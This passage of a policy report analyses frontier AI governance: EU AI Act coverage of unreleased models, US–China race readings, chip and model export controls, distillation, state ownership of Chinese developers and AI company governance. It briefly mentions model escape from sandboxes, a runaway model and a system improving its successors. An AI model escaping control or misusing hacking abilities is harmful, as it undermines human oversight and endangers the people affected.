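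The limits of European power are clearer with open-weight models. The Commission could order a Chinese developer to stop offering a model in the EU, but downloaded copies would stay in use. It could also fine the developer, but it might struggle to collect the money if the developer had no office, staff or paying customers in Europe. The Act gives Europe the most influence over companies that sell closed models there, and those companies already publish the most about their safety testing.

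### Does the law reach models that nobody has released?

The more serious objection is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Article 2(8) similarly excludes such work from the Act as a whole, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing. If they are right, the break-in at Hugging Face may have broken no European rule on models, even though it seems to be the kind of event that the five-day reporting deadline covers.

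The Commission has a serious argument that developers' duties begin before launch. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that may come from a model's "development", wording that would be odd if their duties began only at launch. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The Code of Practice also applies throughout a model's life, including before release, and calls for sandboxes that stop a model from escaping.

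These arguments are strongest for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, or that was already on sale when the accident happened, and weaker for one that it never releases. Suppose Heron's developer keeps it in-house for a year. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets the rules to mean that internal use can count as putting a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for other people, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Heron would probably qualify if it handled customers' complaints, but probably not if it only did research towards a more capable successor, even though a system that improves its successors is among the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

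The AI Office might still learn about Heron. A signatory's Model Report for any product on the European market has to describe how the company plans to develop that product over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. But a description is much less informative than a test, and a developer with no product on the European market would not have to submit a report.

China's registration system also leaves out unreleased models, a gap that the draft SAFE AI Act would narrow in the United States. Europe could amend its definition to cover these models, but most of them run in American data centres, which European officials cannot enter without permission. The Commission can put pressure on the companies that own the models mainly by fining them or restricting their sales in Europe.

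## Are the three powers racing for AGI?

American officials who speak of a race with China usually assume that both countries want the same thing and that the first to get it will gain something the other can't. If both assumptions are right, even a lead of a few months is worth protecting. Otherwise, the United States may be sacrificing a great deal to win a race that China hasn't entered.

### Three readings of the competition

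The winner-take-all reading has the most influence in Washington. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 Cairo Review essay critical of this view, describes it as the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead too large for anyone to challenge. The essay names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a proponent of winning the race. It attributes the corresponding policy of restricting China's access to chips partly to Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser.

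The case for this reading depends on how much AGI could speed up AI research. If it let the leading developer do, for example, ten months' work in one, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Any large speed-up would have a similar effect. The leader would also have to keep its discoveries to itself, because if rivals could copy them through distillation, theft or published papers, the lead might never become decisive.

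Other analysts see the powers as being in different contests. *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes American companies as pursuing AGI while Chinese ones compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Similarly, Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that the American government measures leadership by computing scale, market value and benchmark scores, while the Chinese government measures it by how deeply AI has spread through public services and the economy.

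The third reading is that talk of a race creates one. The Cairo Review's essay calls the race a "self-fulfilling prophecy". American officials feared a Chinese AGI and restricted China's access to chips, China put more effort into making its own chips, and each side could then cite the other's behaviour as proof that the race was real. The essay warns that neither government would know how close the other was to AGI. If Beijing thought American companies were nearing it, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. Either government might attack the other's data centres.

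| | Winner-take-all race | Different contests | Self-fulfilling race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Governments fund the largest training runs, even without customers | Money goes to data centres in the United States, and more of it to factories, devices and robots in China | Spending jumps after news of the other side's progress |
| Secrecy | Developers hide their best models and methods | Chinese developers keep publishing weights to win users | Each side becomes less open as the other does |
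| Policy | Each side denies the other chips and models, whatever the cost to trade | Controls are narrow and leave room for exports | Each side copies the other's controls and cites them as a reason |

The winner-take-all and self-fulfilling readings predict much the same behaviour once a race is under way. They differ on what started the race, so the order of events is better evidence for deciding between them than the behaviour is.

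### What each side declares

The race for global dominance in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan extends beyond AGI to getting the rest of the world to adopt American technology and standards. This contest for users is much like the one Brookings describes in China.

China's published goals are mostly about using AI. It could meet the adoption targets of its "AI+" programme with systems well short of AGI. Brookings adds that the latest five-year plan makes "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving cars, a target industry. But China's ambition in AI predates the American controls. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This weakens the self-fulfilling reading if it is meant to explain why China wants to lead at all.

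Chinese companies are less united on AGI than the official plans are. Brookings finds that they discuss AGI less than American companies do, but names two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. These exceptions matter because DeepSeek and Alibaba are among China's best developers. Other Chinese labs treat AGI as one goal among several. The public evidence therefore suggests that if anyone in China is racing for AGI, it is more likely to be a few companies than the whole industry or the state. Public plans can't rule out a secret government programme, though.

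Chinese companies' products fit the official emphasis on using AI. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a smartphone whose assistant operates apps on its own, although such phones have struggled to get access to major apps like WeChat. Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding abroad, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

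### Where the money and the chips go

By early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for the year, according to Brookings. By October, their capital spending plans totaled as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Brookings also cites a projection that total American spending on AI computing will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

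This money is private, and companies that expect to sell cloud computing and AI services have a reason to build data centres whether or not AGI is near. The spending is evidence that American companies and their investors are betting enormous sums on AI, but not that the American government thinks the first country to AGI wins everything.

Chips are a better basis for comparing the two countries than budgets, because prices, subsidies and definitions of AI spending differ. Epoch AI has mapped where chips end up, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the results in *The Epoch Brief*. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which gives China about a seventh of the American total. Liang gave investors a much lower figure of 5 per cent in May. He may have counted only computing power that developers could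 use for frontier training, and he had a reason to stress the shortage when asking for money. Neither figure includes the American-made chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Brookings explains how Chinese developers get more from fewer chips. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses "sparse attention", which compares each piece of text with a selection of earlier pieces instead of all of them. Many Chinese models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Others store their parameters less precisely, a technique called quantization. Heron, the imaginary model with 400 billion parameters, would need 800 gigabytes of memory to store them at 16 bits each. At 4 bits each, it would need 200, so it could run on fewer chips.

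American companies use such methods too, so efficiency doesn't cancel their advantage in chips. But it makes the seven-to-one ratio a poor guide to the gap between the best models.

### How large is the gap?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he took its score on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the first closed model on public sale that had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The newest leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

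The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It then grew by one day for each of the 29 days that passed without a better open model. Any single figure therefore depends on whether a Chinese developer has just released a model, so measuring a trend requires comparing gaps at the same stage. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

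Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag in hacking is about twice as large as Raschka's figure. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public, so Barry was measuring an older model. Open models trail by less on Epoch's general index, by an average of about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Since Epoch produces both indexes, much of the difference probably comes from hacking itself, a skill at which American models improved sharply in spring 2026.

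Newer tests support a figure between the two. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compared the two models on three simulated networks built for practice attacks. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. In July, the institute had estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

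The long-term trend is less certain than it appears from these numbers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging models from different years by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own era. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish by how long they would take a person. Mozilla fitted trends to this measure and found that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models, now 4.4 months behind, would catch up in about eleven months. This extrapolation is fragile, especially if some open models improve by learning from the closed ones ahead of them.

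All these studies compare open models with closed ones. They also compare China with the United States only because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. They leave out the closed models of Alibaba and ByteDance. They also leave out models that American developers haven't released, so the true American lead is probably longer than the lead among released models.

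A model that is months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

### Europe's place

Europe is not competing to be first. In Dublin on 13 November, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She put the cost of Europe's wider goal, technological sovereignty, at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). At the rate they plan for 2026, the four big American companies would spend €30 billion in under three weeks.

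A blueprint from the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026) reports that the blueprint would concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics. Negele and colleagues put the present share at about 5 per cent, so Europe would have to triple its share while others were also building. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew that fast for four years, it would be 39 times larger, and Europe's would have to be 117 times larger to reach the target, with seven gigafactories supplying only a small part of the increase.

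These plans make most sense as insurance against dependence. A hospital group that runs its software on European computers is less exposed if Washington cuts off a model, as it did in June 2026. The plans fit the different-contests reading well and the winner-take-all reading hardly at all, because a power that expected the first AGI to decide everything would not settle for 15 per cent. Europe does matter to the race through ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The American controls of 2022 drew in the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the machines that China needs to produce advanced chips. The Cairo Review's essay describes both countries as unwilling partners.

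### How Washington restricts chips

In October 2022, the United States imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed under the limits, and Washington then tightened the limits. In April 2025, it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China to comply with earlier rules. The H20 was mainly useful for running trained models (inference), not for training them.

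The United States has since relaxed its export controls enough to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China, but Beijing then limited imports to help its own chipmakers. This fits poorly with the winner-take-all reading, because a government that believed the first country to AGI would win everything, and that its developers were short of chips, would probably buy every chip it could. Beijing may instead expect a long contest in which relying on Nvidia is the greater danger.

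Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing any. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The licence covers the chips, which are goods the Commerce Department clearly has the power to control. Its power to control remote access alone is much less clear, and Congress has been considering a bill to grant that power.

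### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls do not stop Chinese developers from training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar activity. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026).

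Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. The main dispute is over how much distillation explains the narrower gap. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an American official says Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

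Brookings takes the second view, and has the better evidence. Chinese developers publish technical reports on their methods, and American AI leaders have recognised some of these methods as real advances. A student model also learns mainly what its teacher can already do, so distillation could explain why Chinese models follow American ones so closely, but it would be a poor way to overtake them. If American companies managed to block distillation, the gap would probably widen, though nobody has measured by how much.

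### The American controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter on 12 June. Such a letter notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may allow. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's US offices counted as a foreign person.

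Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. The letter itself cited the risk that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day.

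The legal basis was weak for two reasons. The Commerce Department had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government had not published the order, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description and leaked text.

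On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. Four days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, the department ended the whole directive, which had lasted 18 days.

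The order looks more like an emergency response to a security flaw than a settled policy of keeping frontier models at home. It shut out allies and, in practice, Americans as well as rivals, and the government dropped it within three weeks.

### China's draft controls

China proposed its version on 16 October, in a more conventional legal form. Officials had been discussing limits since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The draft from the commerce and science ministries would add 40 technologies to the national list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The main targets appear in the title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced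 agents* (2026).

The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised list comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or comes under foreign control. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account affiliated with state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October.

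The commerce ministry's spokesman explained the draft in an interview published on the news site 凤凰网 (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). China would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find software flaws. Heron does both, so its owner would have to ask officials which rule applied.

If officials only restricted Heron, the rules would depend on how foreigners used it. A bank in Jakarta could send requests to it over the internet, because the draft doesn't count that as exporting technology. Installing Heron on the bank's own servers would count as an export and need a licence. If Heron's owner ran it on its own cloud abroad, it could get an automatic licence. Publishing the weights would also qualify for one, and the draft exempts technology that is already public, so the rules, read literally,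 would make it easier to give Heron to the whole world than to install it for one bank.

The American letter treated remote access as an export, while the Chinese draft does not restrict it. The Chinese draft makes sense for a state that wants foreigners to use its models and also wants to know where the technology goes. It is hard to reconcile with a state guarding AGI as a decisive weapon.

There is also some support for the self-fulfilling reading. The spokesman justified the draft partly by noting that other major economies had their own export controls and that China was following international practice. He also gave reasons that didn't depend on what other countries were doing, including attacks on critical infrastructure by people who obtain such tools. Imitation probably made the controls easier to defend at home and abroad, but the danger was real.

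### Do the chip controls slow Chinese developers?

US chip controls very probably slow Chinese AI development, though the size of the effect is unknown. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. Moonshot has an interest in making the controls look harmful, but the claim fits the rest of the evidence. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and it has to divide those chips between research and serving customers. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought that DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor" if it had unlimited computing power. He isn't neutral either, because Anthropic supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek.

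Critics point out that the gap has shrunk while the controls have been in force. The Cairo Review's essay adds that the controls have cost the world's chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and pushed Huawei to rebuild the supply chain inside China. The cost is a serious objection, but the shrinking gap is a weaker one, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips, and they might already have caught up. Chinese companies also got around the controls for most of this period by renting abroad the chips they couldn't import and by using distillation to save on research.

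The November rule should give better evidence. If it works, Chinese developers will lose many of their rented chips during 2027 and should release major models less often. If Moonshot keeps releasing models every six months or so and stays about three months behind, the chips mattered less than either side thought. If it falls further behind but American companies cut off distillation at the same time, it will be hard to tell which caused the delay. Some Chinese developers also complain of harm to their safety testing, which no measure of the gap would capture.

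### What would settle the question

The clearest sign of a Chinese race for AGI would be a training run as large as the biggest American ones, paid for by the state with no plan to earn the money back. To gather as many chips in China as OpenAI used for Astra, the government would have to take them from companies that now use them to serve customers. It would do this only if it cared more about the result of the run than about the use of AI across the economy. A state shareholding in a developer would not be enough evidence, since governments also invest for profit or influence. A training run of this size might be secret, but it would need a lot of electricity and equipment, and other companies would notice the missing chips.

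Beijing could also take either of two easier steps that would suggest it is racing for AGI. It could lift its limits on Nvidia imports or order its best developers to stop publishing model weights. It had done neither by early December, and its draft export rules make it easy to publish weights. At present, the view that the powers are in different contests best fits China's policy, although the leading American companies, and perhaps DeepSeek and Alibaba, are trying to build AGI.

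Testing whether the race is self-fulfilling requires one side to hold back. Washington did so when it loosened export controls on the H200 chip, and Beijing responded by protecting its own chipmakers. China may have learned from earlier controls not to rely on American supply, which would fit the argument in the Cairo Review's essay, or it may have wanted a domestic industry anyway. A clearer test would be whether China spent less or disclosed more after the US made a concession it had asked for.

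Whether the first country to reach AGI would win depends on what happens as AI takes over more AI research. Measuring the gap between countries in months could be misleading. If progress became three times faster and Chinese developers stayed three months behind, the gap in ability would triple, but Raschka's chart would show no change.

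## State ownership, private ownership and who gives the orders

Owning a developer, regulating it and commanding it are separate powers. An owner receives a share of the profits and usually has votes. A regulator enforces general rules on every company they cover. A government commands a developer when it can tell that particular company what to do, even without citing a general rule. State investors own about 5 per cent of DeepSeek, but the Chinese government can give the company orders that a shareholder of that size could not. The American government owns no part of Anthropic or OpenAI, yet it held back models made by both companies in June 2026.

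### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

DeepSeek relied on money from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund until 2026, when it needed outside investors to pay for computing power. It never announced that first fundraising and, as a private company, has no routine duty to disclose it. One of the few public clues to the price came from a luggage maker that had invested in a fund with a stake in DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that the fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, which values the company at about 351 billion yuan.

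In July the company registry listed a state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, as the direct owner of about 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). This was the state's first stake in the company, and the only one known when Graylin and colleagues called DeepSeek "partially state-owned" that summer.

A second round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in the first round, according to 凤凰网's summary of a report by The Information. The state investors included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks.

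The 27 per cent is a share of the new money, not of the company. It comes to about 28.5 billion yuan, which at that valuation buys 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek. With the first stake, diluted by the new shares, the total is a little under 5 per cent. This excludes any state money in the private funds that also invested.

Almost none of this money carries voting rights. The new investors joined a partnership that holds 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, and *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that they have no voting rights. Liang keeps control through the general partner, the firm that manages the partnership for the investors. He owns 99 per cent of that firm (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*).

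The national fund is the exception, because it bought its first shares directly and can vote them. It probably bought directly in the second round too. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by slightly more than the partnership's holding explains. The difference is 0.16 per cent of the company, almost exactly what the fund's reported second investment of 1 billion yuan would have bought. That would bring the fund's stake to about 0.39 per cent. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced 81.6 per cent of DeepSeek's Chinese company to Liang in August, a stake that the second round would have reduced to about two-thirds of the company. The fund can't outvote him, and no published account reports it having a board seat or a veto.

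State money can also be hard to see. Moonshot's main Chinese company has 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced their ultimate owners and found 18 government bodies with a combined stake of 18.1 per cent. The largest stake, 7.4 per cent, belonged to the national social security fund. Moonshot therefore has much more state money than DeepSeek, though analysts rarely call it a state company. But a pension fund that invests in Moonshot through another fund receives a share of the profits without any say over which models Moonshot releases.

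### Golden shares and party committees

A government can gain influence over a company by attaching special rights to a very small shareholding, known as a golden share. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 per cent of a company, a seat on its board and the right to review content. In January 2023 an entity under the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over a video site and a web browser, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). The subsidiary then appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator.

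A fund connected to the same regulator took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit and chose one of its three directors. AsiaFundManagers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next* reports that this director has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits, and some control over content. The other two directors could outvote him, so a veto matters more than the seat. An analyst quoted in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* says that the golden shares in ByteDance and the social media company Sina brought vetoes over important decisions. In many other deals, outsiders do not know which rights the state received.

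For frontier AI, a golden share would be most useful to the state as a way to learn about models early. A state-appointed director could ask about unreleased models, which Chinese registration doesn't cover. No such director is publicly known to have done this, and the reported rights mostly concern content and corporate decisions.

Other governments use golden shares too. Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) cites Britain, which can veto a move of Royal Mail's headquarters, and the United States, which negotiated rights over US Steel when a Japanese company bought it. Washington could ask for similar rights in an AI developer but hasn't.

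The Communist Party also has its own organisation inside companies. Chinese law requires companies to let party members organise, and the party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three members work. *Corporate Governance in China*, an academic study, finds that the party organisation dominates major decisions in state-owned companies, while in private ones shareholders are normally in control and the party intervenes only sometimes.

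A 2015 policy required state-owned companies to write the party's role into their charters. Lin and Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021) found that by 2018 about 10 per cent of listed state companies had failed to comply, while nearly 6 per cent of listed private companies had made such changes although the policy didn't apply to them. A later count by the same researchers, in Stanford Law School's *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies*, put the share of companies with such changes at 37 per cent, up from 6 per cent in 2018. The summary applies both figures to all listed companies, but the 6 per cent matches the earlier result for private ones, so the 37 per cent probably refers to them as well. The increase is large, but it measures only changes to charters, and a private company may amend its charter to show loyalty and go on making decisions as before.

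### Why companies going abroad refuse state money

Beijing stopped the sale of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, without needing a golden share or a party committee. Manus had closed its Chinese offices in July 2025, moved to Singapore and re-incorporated its parent company there. Meta announced in December that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In a one-line statement on 27 April 2026, China's planning ministry, the NDRC, prohibited the investment and required the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law.

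A few days earlier, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) had reported that officials were telling private companies, including Moonshot, to reject American capital unless the government approved it. These unpublished instructions to selected companies were much closer to commands than to regulation, and they didn't depend on who owned the companies.

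State equity therefore adds little to Beijing's power over a company at home, but it can drive away customers abroad. Graylin and colleagues found that central and local governments in China both want shares in AI start-ups, and that companies planning to expand overseas often resist. A foreign bank's lawyers can't easily measure Beijing's influence over a private developer, but a ministry's name on the share register gives the bank a simple reason to buy from someone else.

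Refusing state money only partly reassures foreign governments, because they also worry about what Beijing could order a company to do. Zhipu was on an American restriction list by February 2025, though government bodies hold only 4.9 per cent of it. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. WireScreen sells ownership data, so it has an interest in presenting shareholdings as important, but it also warns that ownership isn't the same as control.

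### How OpenAI and Anthropic try to bind themselves

In the United States, the worry has been that investors would decide when a dangerous model is safe enough to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to prevent this through their corporate structure.

Both are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This duty is hard to enforce under Delaware law because only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over it, or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A hospital that lost data to a runaway model could sue for its losses, but not over how the directors had balanced these interests.

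OpenAI also has a non-profit foundation that oversees the company. The restructuring described in OpenAI's *Built to Benefit Everyone* (2025) gave the foundation about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft received, and the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further conditions under which the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' returns, on questions of safety.

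On paper this is a strong check, but the people who hold that power are not very independent. When the structure took effect, every director of the foundation except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. The foundation's wealth also depends largely on OpenAI's share price, so halting an important release would reduce the money it has for charity.

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff. After they dismissed him, nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

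Anthropic gives a similar power to people with no financial stake. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) describes trustees who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors. The number they elect was to grow in stages to a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic explained as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024) that the company had not published how large the majority must be. The objection is a good one, because investors would be most likely to use the clause in the kind of dispute the trust exists to settle.

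Neither OpenAI's foundation nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have stopped a release that managers wanted. DeepSeek also keeps voting power away from investors, but one man holds it. The American structures spread the power among more people, which is an improvement if those people are willing to use it, though none of the three structures protects a company from its own government.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

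Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude a supplier's products from military contracts. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes how the dispute reached the courts.

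The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

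The majority's reasoning could matter well beyond this company. Suppose the army buys Heron, the imaginary hacking model, and its developer can still prevent misuse by updating it or making it refuse certain requests. A general could reasonably object that no supplier should be able to switch off a weapon during a war. If the general's view prevails, developers that keep the ability to enforce their limits will lose military business to those that give it up.

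Because the designation was not an order, Anthropic could still keep its limits and lose the contracts. It also persuaded one court to rule against the government. Meta and Manus had much less room to resist, since China's foreign investment law makes the outcome of a security review final. The US government has a stronger instrument than the designation in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act could compel a developer to change how a model behaves.

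### The reported request to stop research

On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). According to people familiar with the matter, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and had also asked the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Officials feared that AI was getting close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet.

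Both companies had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and had told the government first. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. Three days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It is therefore uncertain what the agency asked for, although the companies confirmed in their statement that they were sharing their findings with the government.

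*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's role to a secret regulatory regime. The comparison is apt if the reports are right, because outsiders could neither read a request from the agency nor challenge it. A company could refuse, but the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic would give it reason to hesitate. The NSA has relied on requests before. In 1981 a study group recommended that American researchers voluntarily show the agency their cryptography papers before publishing them, and some did.

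There are good reasons to keep a method of attack secret until people can replace the systems it threatens. A pause in research is harder to justify, because defenders also need to know which systems are weak. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes this case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) and adds that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

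In the autumn of 2026, the Defense Department was defending its decision to call Anthropic a security risk while the NSA, one of its agencies, was relying on the company to keep a dangerous discovery secret.

### The case for a state-run AGI project

Some people conclude that governments should stop relying on private companies to develop AGI. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, a much higher standard than matching people at most economically useful work.

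The commission's proposed Manhattan Project for AGI was less radical than its name suggested. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority. Companies could have kept ownership of the models. The original Manhattan Project also relied on private contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and ran its plutonium reactors for a fee of one dollar, but the government owned the site and decided what happened to the plutonium.

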